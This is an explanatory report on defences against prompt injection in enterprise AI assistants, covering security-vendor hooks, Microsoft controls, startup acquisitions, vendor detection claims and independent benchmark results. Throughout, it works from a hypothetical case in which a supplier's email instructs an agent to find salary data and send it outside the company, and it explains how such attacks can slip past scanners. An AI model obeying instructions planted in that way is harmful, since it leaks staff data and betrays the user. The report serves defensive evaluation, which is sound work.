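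AIDR has a better chance at the third tool call, because the values include an outside address and the salary data, and AIDR's rules can look for sensitive data. That chance shrinks if the agent attaches the file instead of pasting its contents, since the values might then contain only a file name and an address.

CrowdStrike says this is because the user has already submitted the prompt to the model by the time Copilot Studio contacts AIDR. That is a fair reason not to block prompts at this point, but a weaker one for leaving the request and the earlier tool results out of the analysis, because they could show that the salary search came from the supplier rather than the manager.

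The hook can only allow or block an entire tool call. If an administrator writes a rule to redact salary figures, AIDR logs the problem and allows the call with the figures still in it.

Some of these limits come from Copilot Studio's hook rather than from AIDR. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has hooks that let AIDR block or redact both the inputs and the results of tool calls. A similar hook in Copilot Studio would let a security product remove the supplier's email before the model read it.

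Other vendors describe broader analysis of the same messages. Zenity, which specialises in securing AI agents, says it analyses the prompt, the chat history and the results of earlier tools along with the planned call. Zenity's *Inline Prevention* lists attacks driven by external content among the things it detects. Zenity also says it inspects tool results before they return to the user. With this hook, that should be possible only when another tool call follows, because the earlier results arrive with the next message. Zenity notes that it does not evaluate ordinary messages that lead to no tool call.

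Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security* (2025) announces a similar connection, which passes on the planned tool call, user prompts and chat history. The company's *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* says that Palo Alto Networks analyses details of the prompts for malicious intent. That may help against an employee who attacks an agent directly. The payroll manager's prompt is harmless, so Palo Alto Networks would have to find the supplier's attack in the other data. These products all receive much the same fields, so a buyer comparing them needs to ask which ones each product analyses.

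### What the security provider receives

The hook sends company data to another firm. In the payroll case, the second message could contain all forty emails and the third the salary file, even if the provider analyses only the tool's name and values. The provider could also receive data from legitimate work, such as last year's bonuses if the manager asked the agent to find them and email them to the finance director.

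Microsoft warns that a provider may have different data-handling policies and may process or store data outside the customer's region. The customer is responsible for checking the provider's terms. A customer can disconnect the provider at any time, use Defender instead, or build its own security service.

AIDR logs the user's latest message, the conversation history and the tool's input values, though a customer can choose to log only metadata. CrowdStrike offers the connection in two US clouds and one European cloud, and Zenity lists one US and one European address. AIDR asks the customer for permission only to sign in and read a user's profile. That permission doesn't let AIDR open mailboxes or files on its own, so the company data it receives through this connection comes from the agents.

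### Can an outside product check what Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves?

The hook supports custom agents built in Copilot Studio but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, which does its grounding inside Microsoft's service. Microsoft says it never shares prompts or grounding data with third parties. No documentation from Microsoft, CrowdStrike or Zenity describes a way for an outside product to inspect the supplier's email after Copilot retrieves it and before the model reads it.

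Vendors' marketing can give a different impression. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Zenity advertises real-time threat detection and "embedded control" for the assistant, but Microsoft 365 Copilot is not on Zenity's list of platforms where it can block an action before it happens. That list names Copilot Studio, Azure AI Foundry (a Microsoft service for developers) and the coding tool Cursor as available. Zenity may be detecting threats from records that Microsoft releases shortly after each exchange, which would be useful but would not stop the model from reading the email.

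Outside vendors can therefore work before retrieval, on the employee's computer or after the event. A mail filter could catch the supplier's email on arrival. CrowdStrike's network monitoring would log the manager's request and Copilot's summary, but not the email that could explain anything odd in the summary.

### Microsoft's own block on outside email

Microsoft has a blunter way to keep the supplier's email out of Copilot. An administrator can set a rule in Microsoft's data loss prevention service that stops Copilot from using any email from outside the company. The rule identifies outside email by comparing the sender's domain with a list of the company's domains, and doesn't look for injections. The manager can still read the email in her inbox.

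Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google, and Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also applies to old mail, so employees may suddenly get different answers to the same question. It treats mail from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account as external, even when Microsoft's settings link the two as one organisation.

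This rule would stop the payroll attack whether the supplier was dishonest or someone had broken into its mailbox. It would also remove every other supplier's mail from the manager's summaries, which might make them useless to her. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests limiting the rule to likely targets, such as executives. The rule would not help if the attacker had taken over a colleague's account, because that mail comes from inside the company. It also would not cover a supplier's document that an employee had saved to the company's files.

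The rule is off by default. It reached public preview in June 2026, and in November Microsoft postponed general availability from January to June 2027, according to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). An older rule in the same service can stop Copilot from using files with chosen sensitivity labels. If the salary file had such a label, Copilot could not use it even after following the supplier's instruction, but the manager could not use Copilot on it either.

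### What the logs contain afterward

After an attack on Copilot, the audit log would list the emails and files that Copilot opened for the manager's request, including the supplier's email and the salary file, with their identifiers and any sensitivity labels. Microsoft also records whether it detected an indirect injection in each item, so an outside product can see what the built-in filter caught. The product can also look for combinations that the filter missed, such as a salary file in a list that otherwise contains only that day's mail.

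The audit log contains metadata but not the text of prompts and replies, as Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* points out. To get the text, a product needs a separate export, which Microsoft's *aiInteractionHistory* describes as covering prompts, replies and the resources Copilot accessed. With that export, the product could compare the manager's request for a summary with Copilot's access to the salary file. It would still need the supplier's email to find the cause. If it had separate permission to read the manager's mailbox, it could use the email's identifier to fetch and scan it, but the salary data might already have leaked.

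Microsoft controls outside tools' access to even these records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (2026) reports that a script for reading Copilot's compliance records stopped working because Microsoft blocked access to the hidden mailbox folder where it keeps them. The export was a good replacement but omitted the free version of Copilot. It also often stored the text of a reply in an attachment field, with only a pointer in the main field, so a simple script could miss the reply. Microsoft says the export never includes data from AI features that don't save their data to its history service.

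### Gemini in Google Workspace

The same question applies to Google's Gemini assistant when it works with an employee's mail and files in Google Workspace, Google's set of office programs. CrowdStrike lists the Gemini website among the services whose prompts it can log on a Windows computer, but has no separate entry for Gemini inside Gmail, Docs or Drive. Zenity's list of platforms where it can block actions doesn't include Gemini. Neither company claims in these documents to inspect what Gemini retrieves inside Workspace. A filter on incoming mail could still check the supplier's email, since it runs before either assistant retrieves anything.

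## Who bought the AI security startups in 2025, and what happened to their products?

Established security companies bought at least eight AI security startups in 2025. Most buyers wanted the startup's staff and software for a larger product they already sold or were about to launch.

Cisco had done the same a year earlier, announcing in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for weaknesses and sold what Cisco calls the industry's first "AI Firewall". Cisco had invested in the startup a couple of years before and did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Forrester later estimated the price at about $500 million. The deal closed by September 24, 2024, according to an update to Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024).

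### The 2025 deals

The buyers came from different parts of the security business. Palo Alto Networks and Check Point are best known for firewalls, while CrowdStrike and SentinelOne protect employees' computers. F5 protects web applications, and Cato Networks runs secure company networks. Tenable looks for weaknesses in a company's systems, and Snyk looks for them in its code.

| Announced | Buyer | Startup | Purpose | Forrester's figure | Price in the buyer's filing |
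|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Build up its new AI security platform | $650 million | $634.5 million |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Extend risk management to AI | About $105 million | – |
| June 2025 | Snyk | Invariant Labs | Secure AI agents | Not on the list | – |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitor employees' use of generative AI | About $250 million | About $180 million |
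| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Add AI controls to its network service | $300–350 million | – |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Protect models as they answer requests | $180 million | – |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Add guardrails for models and agents | About $300 million | – |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Detect and respond to attacks on AI | $260 million | About $223 million |

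Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot. There were probably other deals in 2025. SecurityWeek tracked 426 security mergers and acquisitions that year, 13 of which involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. Its count of AI companies may include some that use AI for security work rather than protecting AI.

Forrester put the total spent by eight buyers over 18 months at more than $2.0 billion, including Cisco's purchase but not Snyk's. Its eight individual figures add up to about $2.5 billion. Replacing three of them with the prices the buyers reported to regulators brings the sum to between $2.4 billion and $2.5 billion, of which a little under $2 billion comes from 2025 deals.

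### Why the published prices differ

Palo Alto Networks paid $634.5 million for Protect AI, nearly all of it in cash, according to its annual report (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). The company gave no price when it announced the deal. *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (Constellation Research, 2025) cited a figure of about $500 million from the news site GeekWire at the time, and Forrester later listed $650 million.

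Even this figure leaves out $79.4 million in share awards. Palo Alto Networks issued $106.5 million in awards to replace those that Protect AI's employees had held, but counted only $27.1 million toward the price, for work the employees had already done. The rest is pay for work after the purchase. With all the awards included, the deal cost about $714 million.

CrowdStrike reported a price of about $232 million for Pangea, or about $223 million after subtracting the startup's cash. Both figures exclude share awards for future work, which could explain part of the gap with Forrester's figure of $260 million.

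Reported and disclosed prices differ most for Prompt Security. CTech's *This is our AI advantage* put the deal at $250 million, and NAND Research's *Research Note* estimated $250 million to $300 million. SentinelOne paid about $180 million in cash and shares, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to US regulators. Later awards to Prompt Security's staff might account for part of the difference, but the notice contains no figure for them.

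Forrester's figure was higher than the buyer's in all three cases, by 2% for Protect AI, 17% for Pangea and 39% for Prompt Security. Its figures for Lakera, Aim Security and the others could be too high as well.

### What the buyers and the startups wanted

Forrester thinks the buyers were competing for specialist staff, wanted to get products to market sooner than they could by building their own, and wanted evidence that large companies would pay for the products. Above all, it thinks, no major vendor wanted to be the only one without an AI security product.

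Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons for buying Protect AI. It announced the deal on the same day as its AI security platform, Prisma AIRS, and said the startup's products and experts would help it carry out its plans for the platform faster and more fully (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). It wanted the platform to cover everything from checking model files during development to protecting agents in use.

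The buyers' accounts support the idea that they paid mostly for people and time. After a purchase, a company assigns part of the price to assets it can value separately, such as software, and records most of the rest as goodwill. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70.0 million, or 11% of the price. It recorded $515.8 million as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the expected benefits of combining the technology with its own platforms. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, or 6% of the price. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Pangea's staff, growth in new markets and the benefits of integration.

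High goodwill is normal when security companies buy startups. In the same filings, technology and customer relationships made up 14% to 29% of the price of three other startups bought by Palo Alto Networks, and 8% to 15% for three others bought by CrowdStrike. Each company's AI security startup had a lower share than the other three. A low share doesn't mean that the scanner worked badly. CrowdStrike, for example, valued the technology by the royalties it would otherwise have had to pay for it, not by testing how many injections the software caught.

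Neither Palo Alto Networks, which bought Protect AI, nor SentinelOne, which bought Prompt Security, listed customer relationships as a separate asset for the startup it acquired. A shortage of customers was also a reason to sell. Palo Alto Networks says more than 70,000 organisations use its products, and a young company would need many years to build a customer base that large. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, said the deal would let the startup "scale our mission". In SentinelOne's announcement, Prompt Security cited SentinelOne's sales channel and existing customers.

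Forrester also points to pressures that made selling early to a well-funded company look sensible. Security chiefs were under pressure to cut budgets, and many countries wanted products that met their own rules on where data and staff should be located. A small vendor can't meet those rules everywhere.

NAND Research estimated that SentinelOne paid more than ten times what Prompt Security had raised from investors. At the lower price SentinelOne reported, the multiple would still be at least six.

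### Where the products are now

Protect AI's products went into Prisma AIRS. On October 28, 2025, 14 weeks after the deal closed, Palo Alto Networks (2025) released version 2.0 of the platform and announced that this completed the "native integration" of Protect AI. The new version has three main modules:

- AI Agent Security blocks prompt injections and misuse of tools while agents are running. It also finds agents that nobody in the company approved.
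- AI Red Teaming attacks the customer's own AI applications to find weaknesses, using more than 500 specialised attacks.
- AI Model Security examines model files for malicious code, hidden backdoors and signs that someone tampered with the training data.

Injection scanning is one function of one module, AI Agent Security. When it announced the release, Palo Alto Networks did not say which scanner the module uses. The paid product may use a different model from Protect AI's free detector, so the free detector's poor results in recent tests are weak evidence about it.

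After buying Pangea, CrowdStrike used its technology to build AIDR, which it sells as part of Falcon, its main security platform. AIDR can use the software CrowdStrike already has on its customers' computers, whereas Pangea by itself would have had to persuade each customer to install another program. But AIDR still has no documented way to check the supplier's email before Microsoft 365 Copilot's model reads it.

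SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, whose technology it promised in *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* would apply the same safeguards to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to models that customers run themselves. The purchase also included a gateway for MCP tool connections, which scores the risk of each of more than 13,000 known tool servers and can block a call or remove part of it.

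SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security (the yearly value of its subscriptions) had tripled by the quarter that ended on July 31, 2026, according to CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*. CTech describes Prompt Security as one of the fastest-growing parts of that business. SentinelOne's total revenue for the quarter was $292 million, up 21% from a year earlier. The growth shows that SentinelOne can sell the product, but it is weak evidence of how well the product detects injections, because customers may be buying it to control what employees paste into chatbots.

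Robust Intelligence has had the longest time to integrate with its buyer, Cisco, which describes the startup's technology as the core of two Cisco ventures, AI Defense and Foundation AI. Cisco began selling AI Defense in 2025 and promised in its launch announcement that the product would protect both the AI applications a company builds and the ones its employees use. The startup's firewall and automated attacks on models are now features of AI Defense, which is a much broader package.

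CalypsoAI's path is harder to trace. F5's current AI Guardrails product fits the purpose that Forrester gave for the deal.

Forrester expected the startups' products to be easier to integrate than most, because the companies were small, had few products and had built them for the cloud. It still warned customers that nothing would be ready on the first day. It advised them to ask each vendor which features already work, which will come later, and whether AI security is part of an existing subscription or costs extra. Companies that bought directly from one of the startups also need to ask how long the new owner will support the old product, because acquisition announcements mostly describe what the buyer will add and seldom mention what it will stop selling.

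### More purchases in 2026

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of the gateway startup Portkey on May 29, 2026. The company said Portkey would become the core gateway of Prisma AIRS, inspecting traffic and verifying each agent's identity (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product and technology officer, argued that buying startups lets the company integrate products for its customers, who would otherwise have to piece them together themselves to stay current or fall behind while waiting for older platforms to catch up. This argument is reasonable for a customer that already uses Palo Alto Networks throughout, but weaker for one that would have to change its other security products to benefit.

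Model providers have also been buying AI security startups. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which helps companies find weaknesses in AI systems during development (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI "coworkers". According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said it would also continue to improve Promptfoo's free, open-source tool for testing applications built on language models. Promptfoo tests systems before release, so the purchase does not give OpenAI a new scanner for live traffic, but a company could use one supplier for both its agents and their security tests.

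Other buyers in 2026 focused more on what agents are allowed to do. Cisco bought Astrix, the password-manager company 1Password bought Apono, and Check Point moved to acquire Cyata. In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care, lead analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, described all three deals as ways to bring identity security for agents and other software into larger platforms. Identity products control which people and programs can use which data. In the payroll case, one of them might stop a mail-summarising agent from opening salary files, even if the supplier's email contained instructions to open them.

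### Investors still fund independents

Investors have continued to fund independent AI security companies despite the acquisitions. HiddenLayer, a startup in Austin, Texas, raised $100 million in September 2026, bringing its total funding to more than $155 million (Arghire, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, 2026). Its product checks models for tampering before a company uses them, attacks them to find weaknesses, and monitors live systems for prompt injections and attempts to steal the model (SiliconANGLE, *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M*, 2026).

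HiddenLayer (2026) reported that its recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year and that it had signed more than 50 new customers, including banks, insurers and US defence and intelligence agencies. Microsoft runs its own filters in Copilot but has also invested in HiddenLayer through its venture fund, M12.

Three other companies raised large sums:

- Neo Security raised $100 million in July 2026 for a product that controls companies' AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer* (2026).
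- Alice raised $140 million for model defences and guardrails for companies, SecurityWeek reported.
- Harmonic Security raised $50 million in October 2026. More than 100 companies use its software to oversee how their employees work with AI tools, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Harmonic Security raises USD $50 million in Series B*.

Including HiddenLayer's, these rounds total $390 million, well below what Palo Alto Networks paid for Protect AI alone. A shortage of customers led other startups to sell themselves. Harmonic remains independent and is dealing with the shortage through agreements with two distributors, Climb and Distology, to widen its sales.

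Investors and Gartner expect the market to keep growing. *Securing AI the next big growth market* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that spending on securing AI will reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure would be a 68.7% increase, which implies spending of about $2.8 billion in 2026. CrowdStrike called securing AI "the largest market opportunity in our history" when it reported its results for the second quarter of its 2027 financial year. The forecasts cover a much wider market than injection scanners, and CrowdStrike was speaking to its own investors.

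AI security products are still hard to tell apart, despite the money spent in the market. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu built a catalogue that sorts the products by what they protect and how they help, such as by preventing an attack or helping a company recover. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) compares the market to a disorganised grocery store, with overlapping categories and products named for what vendors hope they will do rather than what they can do. Zeltser observes that the same demonstration can support several sales pitches. Some parts of the catalogue are crowded and others are nearly empty, so a company could buy several overlapping products and still need its own staff to cover the gaps.

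### Will injection detection survive as a separate product?

Care told Zorz in October 2026 that standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time" and that gateways and the model providers' own guardrails will absorb it. He expects model scanning to be absorbed too, and thinks it belongs in cloud security, data security or developer tools.

Care is reasoning from the early market for fraud detection, which he helped define as an analyst at Gartner. Vendors first sold separate tools, such as one that recognised a customer's device and another that applied rules to payments. According to Care, this became a real market when buyers realised they had to combine the signals and decide about each payment as it happened. He thinks the AI security products that last will similarly decide what an agent may do at each moment and on whose behalf. In the payroll case, such a product would use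 a scanner's score for the supplier's email as only one input.

The 2025 deals support Care's forecast about scanners better than the three 2026 purchases he cites, which concern agents' identities and permissions. Most of the 2025 buyers were adding AI protection to products they already sold, and Palo Alto Networks now owns both Protect AI's technology and a gateway to run it in. Model providers are also doing more of the scanning themselves, since Microsoft and OpenAI both check for injections inside their own products.

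HiddenLayer's growth suggests that a separate AI security company can do well. Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures, one of its investors, said that security teams had concluded that "AI needs its own category of protection". This is compatible with Care's view that a separate injection scanner can't do well, because HiddenLayer sells injection detection together with model scanning, simulated attacks and protection for coding agents. But its growth is harder to reconcile with his prediction about model scanning, one of the things HiddenLayer is known for.

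Companies still have reasons to buy from an independent vendor. A model provider's filters mainly protect its own services, so they are little help to a company that wants the same rules for assistants from several providers. Promptfoo's customers may now wonder whether OpenAI will put as much effort into testing competitors' models as its own. A large security vendor can be neutral between model providers, as SentinelOne promises to be, but its AI security tools will usually work best with its other products.

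Detection is also improving quickly, as Liu's tests of scanners from 2024 and 2026 showed. That favours specialists that can release a new scanner without waiting for a platform's next version. But a buyer might get much of the same advantage from a platform whose gateway lets customers replace its scanner.

Startups that are still independent may also be bought. Zorz noted that funding for security startups rose by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026 even though the number of deals fell. Care explained that investors favour AI companies because "that is where they believe the exits are", meaning chances to sell their shares at a profit. For many startups, that will mean a sale to a larger company, so a customer who chooses a vendor for its independence could find that it has a new owner before the contract runs out.

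## What do vendors claim, and what would those error rates mean in daily use?

When Check Point (2025) announced its purchase of Lakera, it said the startup's scanner had a detection rate above 98%, a false-positive rate below 0.5% and a delay of under 50 milliseconds. It gave no details of the tests behind these figures. Even if they are accurate, a false-positive rate just under 0.5% could mean thousands of false alarms a day at a large company, because nearly all the text its assistants read is harmless.

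### The published figures

Lakera published other figures when it announced the autumn 2025 release of its scanner, Lakera Guard. It has more on its product page, *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, and its home page, *The leading security platform to secure your AI future*. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* has figures for the product of that name, which CrowdStrike previously sold as Falcon AIDR.

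| Product and place | As of | Detection | False positives | Delay | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, Check Point's announcement | September 2025 | Above 98% | Below 0.5% | Under 50 ms | None |
| Lakera Guard, release announcement | Autumn 2025 | – | As low as 0.1–0.2% | Under 40 ms for short prompts, under about 200 ms for book-length ones | Models tuned to each customer's data |
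| Lakera Guard, product page | May 2026 | 97.7% "PINT score" | 0.16% | Under 17 ms | Lakera's own benchmark, for the score |
| Lakera, home page | November 2026 | – | 0.01% | – | "Production" |
| Falcon Guardian | November 2026 | 99% | – | 100 ms or less | Internal benchmark |

Lakera's false-positive figures differ by a factor of up to 50. They could all be true, because the rate depends on the text scanned, the tuning and the threshold. Lakera's home page gives the 0.01% figure without a detection rate, so a buyer can't tell how many attacks the scanner misses at that setting. A rate from live use also depends on someone reviewing the alarms and deciding which were false.

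The 0.1–0.2% figure has the same problem. Lakera says its scanner learns what normal traffic looks like in each application and adjusts what it flags, and that this has reduced unnecessary alerts by up to 90% within three weeks. The company doesn't say how many attacks the adjusted scanner misses.

Lakera sells the scanner and assembled PINT, the fixed collection of attacks and harmless texts that produced the 97.7%. It also has more than 80 million attack patterns, by Check Point's count, from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick an AI model. These should help Lakera train a good scanner, but they don't measure how well it works.

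CrowdStrike claims 99% "detection efficacy" against "prompt attacks", which a footnote attributes to internal testing. It doesn't define "detection efficacy". If the term means the share of attacks caught, the false-positive rate is missing. If it means the share of all texts classified correctly, even a very poor scanner could reach 99%. If only 10 texts in a million contained injections, a scanner that flagged nothing would classify 99.999% of them correctly. The 99% also can't apply to text that the product doesn't analyse, such as the retrieved emails that a Copilot Studio agent sends along with a planned tool call.

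The claimed delay has changed too. AppSec Santa's *CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR*, a page on a product review site, quoted CrowdStrike's figure as under 30 milliseconds in June 2026. The current figure of 100 milliseconds might reflect a larger model, more checks or a more cautious promise.

In its announcement of the Copilot Studio connection, Palo Alto Networks promises to block prompt injections in real time "without slowing down business productivity", but it gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or delay. Its data sheet, *AI Runtime Security*, does advertise stopping more than 90% of previously unknown command and SQL injection attacks, which target ordinary software and databases. A buyer who skims the sheet could easily mistake that figure for one about prompt injection.

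None of these vendors mentions a test against adaptive attacks. Ramin Farassat, chief product officer of Menlo Security, which sells security for AI agents, doubts that any prompt-injection technology will be "100% safe and complete". He said in SiliconANGLE's *Prompt injection technology in focus for Menlo Security* (2026) that companies should use such technology as one tool among several.

### Ten attacks in a million texts

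Suppose a company's assistants read 1,000,000 texts a day, 10 of which contain injections. The number of injections is invented, but the volume is realistic for a large customer, since Lakera advertises more than a million transactions per application per day.

A scanner with a 99% detection rate catches 9.9 of the 10 on average. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 harmless texts. Only 0.2% of the alarms are real. The general formula is:

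share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of texts that contain injections, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 99% and assumes that someone spends two minutes on each alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.2% | 167 hours |
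| 0.16% | 1,600 | 0.6% | 54 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 34 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 3.7 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 40 minutes |

At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour days just to look at the alarms. At the 0.01% rate on Lakera's home page, one person could look at each day's alarms in half a day, although 91% of them would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless text in 100,000.

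Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the team's workload, because it would add only one real alarm every ten days. That alarm might prevent a serious leak, but the team would still have to find it among 50,000 false ones.

These results depend heavily on how common attacks are. If an attacker sent the company 1,000 malicious emails in one day, about 17% of that day's alarms would be real even at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The real alarms would also resemble one another, which would make them easier to spot than in the hardest case, where an attacker sends a single email to one payroll manager.

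A company can save the staff time by letting the scanner block texts automatically, but then employees may miss harmless texts that it blocks by mistake. If the payroll manager gets forty harmless emails a day and the scanner wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, there is an 18% chance that her daily summary will be missing at least one, which would happen about once every five or six working days. At 0.01%, it would happen about once a year. In either case, she might not notice unless the product shows her what it removed.

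### Long documents and repeated attempts

Neither Lakera nor Check Point specifies whether its false-positive rate is per window, per email or per request. The difference is large for long texts. If the scanner wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless windows, and flags a document when any window exceeds the threshold, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless document with 20 windows is:

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%

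If the payroll manager's forty emails were split into three windows each, there would be a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate for a 20-window document at 0.5%, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.025% of windows.

The calculation assumes that errors in different windows are independent, but windows from one document often share a topic, format and vocabulary. A security manual might set off false alarms in ten of its windows while most other documents set off none. The false alarms would then fall on fewer documents, and the share flagged would be below 9.5%. If no document had more than one false alarm, the share would be 10%, the maximum for 20 windows at 0.5% each. A bigger danger is that the vendor measured the 0.5% on a different kind of text, such as short chat prompts.

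Misses add up in the same way. Suppose an attacker makes 300 attempts and the scanner misses each with a probability of 1%. The chance of at least one miss is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

At ten a day, the company would receive 300 attacks in a month, and the scanner would probably have missed at least one by then. A missed email isn't yet a successful attack.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who sends the same email 300 times will usually get the same verdict each time, so the later attempts add almost nothing to the original 1% chance. But a scanner with an average miss rate of 1% may catch nearly every common type of attack and always miss one rare type, and an attacker who used that type would get through on the first try. Adaptive tests have also shown that attackers who learn from each failure can do much better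 than 300 independent guesses would suggest.

### Independent comparisons

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the most useful independent comparison, but it includes only one of the commercial products in the table. It tested 33 systems that screen the inputs or outputs of language models, and measured detection, false positives, delay and cost. The research organisations Supervised Program for Alignment Research and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA supported the work, and the UK AI Security Institute gave it a grant. None of the researchers works for a vendor of these products, and they declared no competing interests.

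For prompt injection, the comparison used two public collections of attacks and harmless prompts. It included five specialised detectors: Lakera Guard, PIGuard, Protect AI's LLM Guard and two versions of Prompt Guard.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, default settings | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 seconds |
| PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 seconds |

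Lakera Guard's detection rate is a few points below the figure Check Point advertised, but its false-positive rate is 14.4%, which is 90 times the 0.16% on its product page. This is good evidence that a new customer won't get 0.16% on every kind of traffic. It doesn't prove that the 0.16% is wrong, because Lakera offers tuning that the researchers didn't use, and harmless prompts from an injection test may look more suspicious than ordinary business text. For the same reasons, multiplying 14.4% by a company's daily email count would not give a reliable estimate of its false alarms.

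The same caution applies to PIGuard's 0.3%. PIGuard is free software, and its developers trained it on 20 public datasets, which may have included material similar to the test. It also raised far more false alarms on the tool results in Liu's tests.

The study also compared the detectors with general-purpose language models. No general model caught more than 69.2% of the injections, but the researchers had asked these models whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. The researchers acknowledge that a better question might narrow the gap.

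Lakera Guard did worse on harmless requests that the researchers had wrapped in jailbreak techniques, flagging 81.9% of them. The researchers counted these flags as false positives because the underlying requests were harmless. A company might reasonably disagree, since it is unusual for an employee to disguise a cooking question as a jailbreak. The false positive rate therefore depends on whether the test counts such cases as errors.

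Test material can also favour one product by accident. In an early run of BELLS-O's harmful-content tests, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful texts, far ahead of its competitors. Waibl and colleagues realised that an altered Mistral model had written part of the test. They had a different model paraphrase those texts, and the score fell to 94%.

A vendor that runs its own comparison has more reason to favour one product. BELLS-O criticises the AI Guardrails Index because its publisher, Guardrails AI, sells products that come first in most categories. *Gate AI* (2026) compares a scanner with Lakera Guard at matching false-positive rates. The method is sensible, but the comparison comes from a competitor and takes Lakera's false-positive rates from other people's papers, at least one of them from 2024. *Gate AI* also attributes Lakera's 0.1–0.2% figure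 to an internal content-moderation benchmark, but Lakera's announcement links the figure to tuning on customers' data and mentions that benchmark separately, for a different model.

*ContextLure*, a November 2026 academic study, tested Lakera Guard in conditions closer to those of an enterprise assistant. It used AgentDojo to plant injections that exploit an earlier, harmless conversation between a user and an agent. The strongest version of the attack succeeded 44.6% of the time without a defence, 16.5% with Lakera Guard and 6.2% with another detector (*ContextLure*, 2026). The results have no confidence intervals, so the order of the two detectors is uncertain. Lakera Guard clearly helped, but it did not come close to stopping the attack.

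*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared three free tools, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. LLM Guard caught every attack but had the most false positives, while Vigil had no false positives but caught fewer attacks. These results may not carry over to other data, since *PIArena* (2026) found that defences which had done well in their original tests generalised poorly to new datasets and attacks.

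None of these comparisons is a fair test of the products in this market. A fair test would run Lakera Guard, Falcon Guardian, Prisma AIRS, Prompt Security, F5's AI Guardrails and Cisco AI Defense on the same business emails and tool results, with settings that each vendor had approved. BELLS-O includes no agents, multi-turn conversations or real company traffic. For most of these products, a buyer must rely on the vendor's figures or run its own trial. Lakera's *Baselining Performance Metrics* makes a trial somewhat easier by explaining how to measure Lakera Guard's detection rate, false positives and delay on the customer's own labelled examples.

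### Harmless texts with suspicious words

Scanners have a well-known weakness: they can flag harmless messages like the IT department's notice about travel expenses, which told staff to disregard last month's instructions. Many injections tell a model to ignore or disregard something, so a classifier trained on them can learn to react to those words and give little weight to the rest of the sentence.

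Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject to test for this weakness. They compared word frequencies in known attacks and in ordinary prompts to find trigger words, which are much more common in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. After checks by the model and by people, the test had 339 texts, 113 for each number of trigger words.

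The researchers also used other harmless texts and two collections of attacks, one of them Lakera's PINT. The results are for the 2024 versions of the products. PIGuard is the later name of the researchers' own scanner.

| Scanner | NotInject texts wrongly flagged | Other harmless texts wrongly flagged | Attacks caught | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
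| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% | 7.9 seconds |

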